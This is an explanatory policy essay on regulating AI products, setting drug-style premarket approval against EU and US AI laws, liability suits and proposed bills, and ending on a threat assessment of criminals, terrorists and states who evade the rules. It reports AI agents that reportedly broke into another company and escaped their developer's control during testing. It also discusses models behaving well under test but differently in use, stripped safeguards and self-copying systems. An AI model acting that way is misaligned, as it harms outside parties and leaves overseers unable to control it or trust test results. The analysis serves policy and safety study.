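# Making AI products safe and effective when criminals and states evade the rules

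## Safe and effective products, and the actors who ignore the rules

Approval regulation bars anyone from selling or using a product until an authority has accepted evidence that it meets a set standard. Governments apply it to medicines, aircraft and nuclear power stations. Many people want a similar rule for artificial intelligence (AI), so that a company would have to show that a system is safe before releasing it. But criminals, terrorists and some governments will not apply for approval, and the systems they use instead may be so badly built that even their owners cannot control them. An evader here is a person, group or state that deliberately builds, obtains or uses AI in breach of the rules. Designers of an oversight regime have to decide what to require of lawful companies and then what to do about evaders.

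### What a drug company has to show

People usually have US drug law in mind as the model. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may put a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, and the applicant must submit full reports of its safety investigations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal agency that approves drugs, judges whether a drug is safe and effective under the conditions of use on its label. "Effective" means that the drug does what its maker claims under those conditions. A drug can be safe in this sense without being harmless. One that is safe at two tablets a day may kill at forty, a dose the approval does not cover.

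The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc* (1973) concerned a company that had applied to sell a drug, Lutrexin, under the Act of 1938. The FDA told the company that its studies were too poorly controlled to justify its claims of effectiveness, but let the drug onto the market because the 1938 Act allowed it to judge only safety. In 1962, Congress added a requirement that drugs be effective. An expert panel reported that the company had not met the new requirement, the FDA gave notice that it intended to withdraw approval, and the company went to court.

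The new requirement was "substantial evidence" of effect. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude from them, fairly and responsibly, that the drug will have the effect its label claims. The Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972) quotes the definition in full. A controlled study normally compares patients who get the drug with similar patients who do not, so testimonials from satisfied doctors are not enough.

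The applicant bears the burden of proof. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse a drug if results show it to be unsafe, but also if the company did not run adequate tests by all reasonably applicable methods, if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to tell. A lack of evidence is enough for refusal, so the agency need not prove that the drug is dangerous. Advocates of AI approval want to borrow this feature above all.

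The FDA's *The Drug Development Process* describes a procedure that starts with laboratory and animal tests and goes on to trials in people. According to UNC's *Summary of the Clinical Trial Phases*, phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people over several months, and researchers watch what the drug does in the body and which side effects appear as the dose rises. The FDA's *Step 3* reports that about 70% of drugs move on to phase 2, which enrolls up to several hundred patients and lasts between several months and two years. Phase 2 trials are still too small to show whether the drug will benefit patients, but they yield more safety data and help researchers design phase 3. Only about a third of the drugs in phase 2 reach phase 3, which is meant to show whether the drug benefits patients and enrolls 300 to 3,000 volunteers over one to four years. So about 23 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials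 reach phase 3.

The company then files a New Drug Application. Biotility's *Drug Development Overview*, from the University of Florida, describes this as the full story of the drug. It includes every study from the animal work onward, the proposed label, safety updates and information on drug abuse. FDA teams review the application and approve or reject the drug. After approval, the agency keeps monitoring safety, and phase 4 studies may enrol several thousand more people.

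The application therefore covers misuse as one item in a file about proper use. Police and customs officers deal with people who make drugs in a kitchen, under other laws, and nobody expects clinical trials to stop them.

### Why software grew up without a gate

In *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about keeping control of intelligent machines, Stuart Russell contrasted this procedure with the software industry's rules, which he described as "the empty set". Russell, a Berkeley computer science professor and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, complained that a handful of programmers could release an upgrade affecting billions of people with no outside check. Legislatures have since passed AI statutes that include several kinds of tests.

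Russell partly attributed the absence of rules to Silicon Valley's fierce opposition to regulation. He is probably right, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since drug companies also dislike regulation and are regulated anyway. Medical software, which the FDA reviews as a medical device, is the exception and gives a better idea of the difficulty. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts roughly 1,450 authorized devices with AI in them since 1995.

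The FDA's authority depends on what the maker intends the software to do. It can cover software for diagnosis, but mostly excludes hospital administration software, lifestyle apps and electronic patient records. This scheme works poorly when a maker sells a program for no particular purpose and people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA also evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterwards, whereas AI products change after release. Congress partly addressed this in 2022 by allowing makers to file a plan of changes in advance, so that a change within the plan needs no new submission.

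Even this review is less demanding than the one for drugs. Most of the devices were authorized by showing they were "substantially equivalent" to something already lawfully on sale. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service reports, the FDA does not appear to have authorized any device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Generative AI prompts most of the calls for approval, yet it has barely been through the one US review of software that resembles what those calls propose.

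AI programs are also harder to police than unapproved drugs because copying them takes only an internet connection. Inspectors can look for the ingredients, factory and shipment that an unapproved drug needs.

### Models, weights, safeguards, agents and compute

Most of the argument is about large language models. A model is, roughly, a huge circuit with adjustable numbers. In training, a computer makes quintillions or more small adjustments to those numbers to improve the circuit's performance on a vast body of data. According to *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, the ChatGPT of that time had 175 billion of these numbers and learned to predict the next word from several hundred billion words of text.

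A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers offer hosted models, keeping the weights on their own computers and giving customers access through accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The difference is close to decisive for enforcement, because closing a customer's account cuts off access to a hosted model, but a developer has no way to take back weights that have been downloaded.

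An engineer can also look at every number in a model's weights and still not know how the model produces an answer. AI inspectors have no equivalent of the design drawing that an aircraft inspector can check a wing against. They mostly have to test the model's behaviour, and tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to try.

A design constraint is a property that a rule or a developer requires of a system, for example that it refuses certain requests or that people can shut it down. A safeguard is a measure that implements the constraint. Developers build some safeguards into the model, for instance by having people rank its possible answers and then training it towards the kind they prefer. Russell told the senators that this training makes answers such as help with biological weapons less frequent but does not eliminate them. Other safeguards are in the service around the model,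 where software can screen requests and the provider can check who is asking.

An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal using software tools, with little human direction. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a Senate forum that December that laboratories were experimenting with agents, which have since become ordinary products. He also pointed out that an AI system can do damage without a body, since it can already send email, buy goods and services, and hire people to carry out physical tasks.

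Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Engineers measure training compute in operations (FLOP). The testimony quotes an estimate by the investor Ian Hogarth that compute budgets for the largest projects grew 100-million-fold between 2012 and 2023. Few organizations can pay for that much compute. Frontier developers are those that train the most capable models of their time, and it matters a good deal how much evaders depend on them.

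### Russell's argument

In his July testimony, Russell said that AI can be regulated and that it is not too late to try. He noted that governments already regulate nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches, and that food safety experts had told him sandwiches have far more rules than AI. The principle in each case is that the provider must show that the product meets stated safety criteria before anyone deploys or sells it. Russell accepted that a product would not be deployed or sold if its provider could not show this.

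He acknowledged that nobody knows how to write a criterion that would prohibit exactly those systems that threaten human survival. Regulators also can't approve a standard template, as they can for nuclear reactors, because existing methods of making models safer let too much unsafe behaviour through. He therefore proposed a minimum set of requirements. Some behaviours should be unacceptable, including a system copying itself, breaking into other computers or giving guidance on biological weapons. A system that does any of these should come off the market at once, perhaps with a fine for the provider. Every provider should also include a mechanism that demonstrably shuts down the system and any copies. He called these requirements necessary but not sufficient for safety.

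In December Russell asked for proofs that systems will not cross such lines, but five months earlier he had told the same Senate that the inner workings of these systems are largely impossible to understand. Read strictly, the rule would keep most large models off the market. He seems willing to accept that. A government that is not willing will have to accept weaker evidence, probably test results, and specify how much testing is enough.

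Russell discusses evaders at the very end of his testimony. He lists four lines of research into AI that is safe by design and expects that governments will one day be able to mandate the results, but concedes that none of these approaches addresses bad actors who deliberately deploy highly capable but unsafe systems for their own ends. This could lead to a loss of human control on a global scale. Freely available models make this more likely, and "policing the spread of software seems to be essentially impossible". He suggests moving the check into the hardware, with chips that will not run software lacking the required safety properties.

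The book had made the same point four years earlier, in a short passage on page 253 under the heading "Misuse". Russell wrote that criminals, terrorists and rogue nations would have an incentive to get around any constraint on the design of intelligent machines so that they could use the machines to control weapons or to plan and commit crimes. He worried more that "they would fail by losing control over poorly designed intelligent systems" than that their schemes would succeed. The worst such systems would be ones with evil objectives and access to weapons.

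A group that evades the rules skips the work that the rules exist to compel, so it ends up with a system that nobody has made controllable, and it then gives that system a harmful goal. Russell predicts that such systems will tend to harm their owners, but he cites no case of it. The prediction matters to enforcement because, if it is right, even a ruthless government has a selfish reason to want the rules to hold. Russell hopes that people will come to see building uncontrolled AI as suicidal, like creating a pandemic organism. That selfish reason largely disappears if the schemes mostly work.

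He became less hopeful about enforcement between his two accounts. In 2019 he saw "a very serious policing problem" and proposed an international campaign against cybercrime as a first step. By 2023 he thought policing software was almost impossible.

### The objection that only the law-abiding comply

Many people first object that such rules bind only those who would have behaved well anyway. They expect careful companies to spend years on paperwork while criminals carry on as before. A harsher version of the objection is that the rules do harm by slowing down the people who might have built defences.

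Russell answers in the book that people also break the laws against murder, and nobody concludes that we should repeal them. He is right that a rule can be worth having even if some people break it, and requiring approval would also reduce accidents with lawful products, which is the main purpose of drug approval. But the analogy is limited, because one murderer can kill a limited number of people, while people fear that a single AI system might do unlimited damage.

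Suppose that 100 groups would each build a system with an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With no rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%. If 99 groups obey a rule that makes their systems safe, the chance falls to 5%. So a rule can be useful even if somebody disobeys it and one failure is enough for a catastrophe. But the group that disobeys isn't chosen at random. It may well be the one that wanted a weapon, and its chance of causing a catastrophe may be 50%. The objection that somebody will disobey is strongest when most of the danger comes from the few who won't comply.

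Another reply is that actors who evade the rules mostly use AI made by lawful firms. A criminal gang lacks the money and compute to train a frontier model, so it will open an account, download a model or steal one. If so, rules on lawful developers also affect evaders, because they shape the products evaders use. The analogy with drugs would then fail in a way that helps the regulator, since someone making drugs in a kitchen does not depend on a pharmaceutical company in this way.

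Russell's papers contain some support for this. The testimony describes researchers who took an AI system for discovering medicines and used it to propose toxic compounds. It produced forty thousand in under six hours. The December statement warns that open models give bad actors existing capabilities for free, and repeats an estimate that a disinformation campaign which cost Russia about $20 million in 2016 would now cost closer to $1,000. These are reasons to expect evaders to borrow existing technology, but they do not establish how many do, and they date from 2023 or before.

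In the same statement, Russell says that removing the safeguards from an open model is trivially easy, which is the main difficulty for the reply. The reply works only if evaders get their systems from lawful firms and the safeguards stay in place afterward. If only the first is true, regulated companies would be supplying the evaders. Saying that evaders "mostly" use commercial products also leaves out how dangerous the exceptions are. If nine evaders in ten use commercial products and the tenth is a state with its own chips and engineers, that state may account for most of the danger.

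The reply still needs to be tested separately for each kind of evader and each route. The useful evidence would be records of which systems criminals and states have used, how they got them, and whether the safeguards were still working at the time.

### What a designer has to do, in order

The order matters because each task depends on answers from the ones before it.

1. Choose the legal test. Decide which systems need approval, what their developers must show and how much evidence is enough, given that nobody can yet prove a large model safe.
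2. Work out who will evade that test, and why. A fraudster, a terrorist group and a government differ in money, skill and patience, and a stricter test may tempt some firms that would have obeyed a milder one.
3. Check whether evaders really do lose control of their systems. The answer affects which harms to prepare for and whether evaders can be persuaded that the rules serve them too.
4. Close the routes of evasion one at a time, starting with accounts on hosted models, where a provider can still watch and refuse. Models that people download, copy or steal come next, and then the chips and computing power that anyone needs to train or run a model without a provider's help.
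5. Decide whether to build enforcement into the chips themselves. This promises the most and asks the most of governments, manufacturers and users, so it makes sense to know first what the other routes leave open.
6. Catch and punish the criminals who get through, which requires evidence that will stand up in court and cooperation across borders.
7. Find ways to get states to comply. No police force can arrest a government, so this takes inspection, bargaining and pressure.
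8. Limit the harm from whatever still gets past, and then test the regime as a whole, since an evader needs only one route that its designers left open.

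## Choosing the legal test for AI products

A government that wants to hold AI companies responsible for the safety of their products can choose from five legal instruments, and most real laws combine two or three of them.

| Instrument | Who judges | On what evidence | When | What failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A government agency | Tests that the applicant had to run | Before release | The company cannot sell |
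| Conformity assessment | The maker, or an accredited body for riskier products | A technical file compared with published requirements | Before sale | Fines, withdrawal from the market |
| Licensed auditors | A private organization with a government licence | The company's records, practices and test results | At intervals, while the company operates | Fines, or referral to a minister |
| Company charter | A legislature or a chartering authority | The company's ownership, board and conduct, as well as its products | Before the company operates, and at each renewal | Loss of the right to operate |
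| Liability | A court | Proof of harm or unlawful conduct | Afterwards | Damages, penalties, court orders |

### Where drug-style approval fits badly

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the drug approval model would work for frontier AI. They argue that approval regulation is powerful because it links the duty to test with the regulator's veto. Firms accept detailed rules about how to run a trial because they need the results to win approval. And because a drug company earns most from its newest products, even a rich one has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug.

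The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, reaches a similar view in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) by looking at penalties. Large technology firms often treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company cannot sell a drug without approval. The institute also credits the FDA with producing knowledge, because companies had little reason to find out how their drugs worked until the agency demanded evidence.

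Carpenter and Ezell doubt that these advantages would carry over easily to AI, partly because the product is harder to define. A drug remains the same molecule for years after the FDA approves it. A company can change an AI model's behaviour by training it further (fine-tuning) or by adding software that lets it act, and its customers can often do the same. The regulator would have to decide which changes make a new product. It would also lose some of its evidence, because it can pool the experience of thousands of patients only if they all took the same drug.

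AI regulators also have to deal with unknown harms. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they can estimate how often from large samples. An AI regulator may be able to name a harm but not estimate its probability, and there may be other harms that no one has thought of. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its flaws. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also learn to behave well during tests but differently in use.

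A drug that fails its trials rarely hurts anybody, but thieves can copy an unreleased AI model and rivals can build something like it. Requiring approval only before sale may therefore be too late, and the regulator might need to approve large training runs or even the operation of data centres. Lax rules in one country could also endanger others, which makes common minimum rules more important for AI than for medicines.

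Finally, drug regulators get a lot of help from other institutions. Trials need hospitals and statisticians, and insurers won't pay for a product that is not on their lists. In banking, US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. AI developers do not yet face comparable outside checks, although computing suppliers may be able to see a very large training run.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of eventually requiring approval, with both tests and a veto. They would first learn from lighter rules, such as registration, incident reports and common testing methods. US drug law developed this way. The 1906 Act let officials inspect and remove drugs only after sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness came in 1962. European regulators started with weaker standards and moved towards the American ones, which may reassure people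 who fear a race to the bottom.

The weak point, as they admit, is that a catastrophe may happen during the learning period. Drug regulation took most of a century to mature, and its early disasters were mostly limited to people exposed to a particular drug. A designer who believes AI risks are very large can't assume that AI regulation can safely take as long.

The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style review works best on finished applications, where reviewers can identify a product's purpose and check whether it works. It expects general models to need something closer to bank supervision. Reviewing finished applications makes the legal test easier to write, but it does little to stop people who evade the rules, because someone planning a fraud or a weapon wants the underlying general model, not an approved application such as an X-ray reader.

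### How the 510(k) gate weakened

Premarket review can also become less effective while remaining mandatory. Most AI medical devices reached the US market through the equivalence route, known as 510(k). The FDA compares the new device with an older one, called the predicate, and usually does not ask for clinical trials.

The shortcut sensibly spares simple devices such as thermometers a new trial. But a device cleared this way can serve as the predicate, or point of comparison, for the next. Suppose each new version of a scanning program can find 2% fewer tumours than the last and still pass as equivalent. After ten versions that each passed, the program could find only 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, of what the original found. The numbers are invented, and the FDA can ask for more data when it sees a problem, but losses can accumulate this way under any test that compares a product only with its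 predecessor.

AI developers would press hard for such a shortcut because they release new versions often and each resembles the last. A regulator could limit the cumulative drift across versions by comparing each one with a fixed baseline and requiring a full review after a set number of versions.

Companies also fail to meet conditions attached to an approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had promised 85 further studies. Five years later, they had fulfilled 26 of those promises, or 31%. A regulator that approves a model on condition that its developer tests it later should probably make the approval expire if the developer does not submit the results.

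### Europe's rules on models and software

The European Union relies mainly on conformity assessment. Its AI Act of 2024 requires providers to check high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or score borrowers, against the Act's requirements before sale. For most uses on the high-risk list, providers carry out this check themselves. These duties do not yet apply.

The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. These rules don't require approval before release. Providers must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Article 51 presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model against attack, reduce the serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the weights secure.

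The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. Under Article 93 it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. So Europe has a strong power to take a model off the market, but can use it only after the company has released the model. That may be soon enough for a hosted model, but not for weights that people have already downloaded.

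The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also of 2024, deals with security flaws that criminals can exploit. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. An AI program that a customer installs would normally count. Manufacturers must design these products securely and fix vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. The highest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover. Most manufacturers assess their own products, but an outside body must assess those in more sensitive categories.

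This Act covers whether an attacker can break into the product, but not whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. A designer needs to test for both because a secure program can still give dangerous help.

### Paying for harm afterwards

The hardest part of approval is listing the possible harms in advance. Liability avoids this because a court looks at a harm that has already happened. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

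Under one clause, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because a third party also contributed to the damage, so a company whose defective product let a hacker in can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker. This gives the company a reason to think about criminals even where no regulator requires it to.

American states are trying to hold AI companies liable under much older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the testing of its models, including the July incident in which its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*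 (2026) describes one claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and another for public nuisance, meaning harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, but a court might count them differently. The state's other requests could hurt OpenAI more. It wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes in how the company works.

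OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem every major laboratory has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

A rule that applied only at the point of sale, which is how people usually imagine the drug model, would not have stopped the incident, because OpenAI was still testing the agents. An approval regime would also have to cover testing, much as drug law does by requiring permission for trials in people.

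Florida sued OpenAI in June over harms it attributes to ChatGPT. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Florida also named Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant, and a personal claim may worry an executive more than a corporate fine does.

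Liability still has limits. Claimants have to trace harm to a particular system, which the AI Now Institute regards as a significant barrier, and damages don't help if a catastrophe bankrupts the defendant. They also don't deter criminals who can't be found or foreign governments with immunity.

### State disclosure laws and the FRONTIER Act

The American laws written for frontier developers rely on disclosure. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with safety and testing obligations, in 2024. The following year the state enacted SB 53, which Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls the nation's first law regulating frontier developers. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties and must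 publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar coverage. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a related statute, SB 315. In California and New York, a developer can release a model without prior approval if it publishes what the law requires.

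In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill that adds auditors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a system without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

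The duties rise with the size of the developer:

- Every frontier developer publishes a report on the capabilities and risks of each new model when it deploys the model, and tells the government about critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. It must also register, publish a risk plan and pay for an independent audit each year of whether it follows the plan.
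- A very large frontier developer, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also hire an independent verification organization, which the government licenses.

An ordinary auditor checks whether a company kept its own promises, but the licensed verifier has to judge whether the promises are good enough. To do this, the verifier asks whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug reviewers also weigh benefits against risks, but they can estimate both from trial data. Under the bill, each verifier proposes its own methods in its licence application, so the problem that Carpenter and Ezell identified falls to the verifier instead of the agency.

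According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing, whereas drug law puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Penalties are up to $1 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order, which is a crime if done wilfully.

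The think-tank newsletter Policy Gradients defends using private verifiers on the grounds that specialists in the industry have more expertise and capacity than the Department of Commerce. That is probably true for now. The danger is that a company will pick and pay a lenient verifier. The bill requires verifiers to show that they are independent of the industry and to disclose their funding. A verifier can lose its licence if models it has verified lack adequate protection, unless it spotted the fault and the developer ignored its advice. Congress's auditors would also report each year on the market for verifiers and their independence, so the sponsors seem to know that there may not be enough good ones.

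Under the bill, the compute threshold can only rise, even though the new Under Secretary for AI Security must take account of more efficient algorithms when reviewing it. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, which would be a reason to lower the threshold.

### The rewriting of the federal bill

Much of the fight over the FRONTIER Act has been about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave generally applicable law in place, which seems to leave room for suits like California's. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes an earlier draft from the same sponsors that would have put a three-year freeze on state rules about how companies build AI. Axios'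 *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress against the freeze.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. On 19 November Trahan released a new outline with "floor preemption", which would override state laws less protective than the federal one but keep those that are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without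 him. She has not released the full text, and any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

A federal floor would preserve stronger state rules, but someone has to decide which rules are stronger. New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident. California usually gives 15 days, but only 24 hours when the danger is imminent. A judge comparing either law with a federal one might find it stricter in one respect and looser in another.

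### Charters, shutdown powers and federal vetting

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic congresswoman, has proposed going much further. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which is so far an outline without bill text. Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would charter the smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass safety tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release, and safety inspectors could order a shutdown directly. Executives would certify compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury.

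Under the charter, the government approves companies rather than models, so it does not have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one. But the outline does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that trains its own fraud detector would count as one. Legislators would also have to vote on individual firms, which invites lobbying.

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the narrower AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, it would require companies developing advanced systems to maintain ways to suspend or shut them down, which could include cutting off users. Russell urged the Senate to adopt a similar requirement in 2023. Like a recall, a shutdown requirement works best for hosted models.

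Federal vetting before release has had support even from within the AI industry. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable systems, with tests that a model must pass before deployment. In September 2026 he and the heads of other leading laboratories backed a call to slow the development of AI capabilities. President Trump dismissed the idea and wondered when business leaders had ever asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. His administration had already opposed much milder rules. In February a White House letter helped defeat a Utah bill that would have required safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

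The administration has preferred a voluntary White House accord with AI companies. An accord is quick to reach and can cover things a statute would take years to define, but a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty.

### Does licensing protect the big companies?

When a market leader asks for a licensing regime, people reasonably suspect that it wants to keep competitors out. Compliance has large fixed costs, which weigh more heavily on small companies. A $20 million annual safety programme, for example, would take 0.4% of revenue at a company earning $5 billion and 40% at one earning $50 million. The AI Now Institute, which favours strong regulation, describes the FDA as a clear case of regulatory hurdles reducing competition. It also worries about the agency's dependence on industry fees and about staff moving between the agency and industry.

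The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply by pointing to its size thresholds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* quotes Obernolte's statement that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". A start-up would not face the annual audit until it had spent $1 billion on AI, and a company of that size could presumably afford one. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, adds that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would have the lightest duties.

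This handles costs well but influence less well, because the bill would have each developer's risk plan incorporate widely accepted industry practices, which the biggest companies are well placed to define. Jayapal would address their power directly by forbidding a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them. But her plan would also make every small AI company apply for a charter, the burden that critics of licensing fear most.

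Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel that inconsistent state rules weigh most heavily on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Schruers's complaint about inconsistent rules is plausible without that estimate.

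Carpenter and Ezell raise the possibility that approval works only where there are few enough firms for a regulator to watch. If they are right, a regime that opened the market to hundreds of frontier developers would make the regulator's job harder. Exempting small developers is fair to the honest ones, but it also reduces safety because anyone who wants to stay unnoticed can use the exemption.

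### Who falls outside

| Law or proposal | Who or what falls outside |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Systems used only for defence or national security; research and prototyping before release; people using AI for purely personal purposes; foreign states that never offer a model in the EU |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Products made only for defence or national security; open-source software that nobody supplies commercially; tools that criminals build for themselves |
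| EU Product Liability Directive | Non-commercial open-source software; companies seeking compensation; purely financial losses |
| California and New York frontier laws | Developers whose models fall below the compute threshold; smaller frontier developers, for the main duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Models at or below 10²⁶ operations; low-revenue developers, for audits; risks from lawful federal activity; foreign developers with no US commerce |
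| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers of less advanced systems; people running copies that the developer does not control |
| Jayapal's charter | Individuals, gangs and governments that are not companies |
| White House accord | Everyone who did not sign |
| California's suit | Every developer that is not a defendant |

Most of these exclusions have a good reason. Few legislatures would let a product regulator supervise their armed forces, and making a student file a risk plan would be absurd. The revenue tests are harder to defend on safety grounds. A laboratory with rich investors and no customers could spend several billion dollars on a frontier model and avoid the FRONTIER Act's audits, because it would need revenue above $50 million to count as large. It would have to report safety incidents, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order against it, but no outsider would have checked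 its work beforehand.

The other common trigger for legal duties is selling a product. Criminals who run a model for their own use may never sell anything, so a product law reaches them only through the companies that supply them. The FRONTIER Act usefully counts the release of a model's weights as a possible "substantial modification", which would require a new risk report at the last point when the developer still controls the model.

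That report will help only if it covers deliberate evasion. A model could pass a test of how it treats ordinary customers even if a stranger could easily remove its safeguards. A designer worried about evaders should therefore require evidence from people who have tried to remove the safeguards, and evidence that the weights are hard to steal, whichever of the five instruments the legislature chooses.

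## Who evades the rules, and why

A gap in a product law matters only if someone dangerous wants to use it. The FRONTIER Act would not cover either students who train small models or foreign intelligence services, and a regulator with a limited budget needs to know which to worry about. The usual tool for this is a threat assessment, a written judgement of who is likely to break a rule, what they would gain and how they would do it.

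### Building the assessment

1. Start from the constraint. For each thing the rules forbid a system to do, list who would want it done. This keeps the list from filling up with everybody who is frightening.
2. Describe each of these actors by aim, resources, patience, exposure to punishment and what the constraint costs them.
3. Work out which routes to an unconstrained system each actor can afford.
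4. Compare the result with recorded cases, noting how large each case was and how much of it a person directed.
5. Write down how the cases came to light, rank the actors, and repeat the exercise whenever a much stronger model appears.

A first draft of the second step might look like this.

| | Criminals | Terrorists | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Money, usually soon | Deaths, fear, political change | Intelligence, military advantage, sometimes money |
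| Resources | From a few thousand dollars to a well-equipped gang | Usually little money and few specialists | Budgets, engineers and laboratories, in a few cases their own chips |
| Patience | Hours to weeks, then an easier target | Can plan for years, but each month risks discovery | Months to years |
| Exposure to punishment | High at home, low where the police won't cooperate | Arrest ends a plot, but prison deters few who expect to die | Sanctions and retaliation; officials rarely face arrest |
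| Cost of a design constraint | Some income, or the price of a substitute | The whole plan, if the model would have supplied a missing skill | A capability that rivals may keep |

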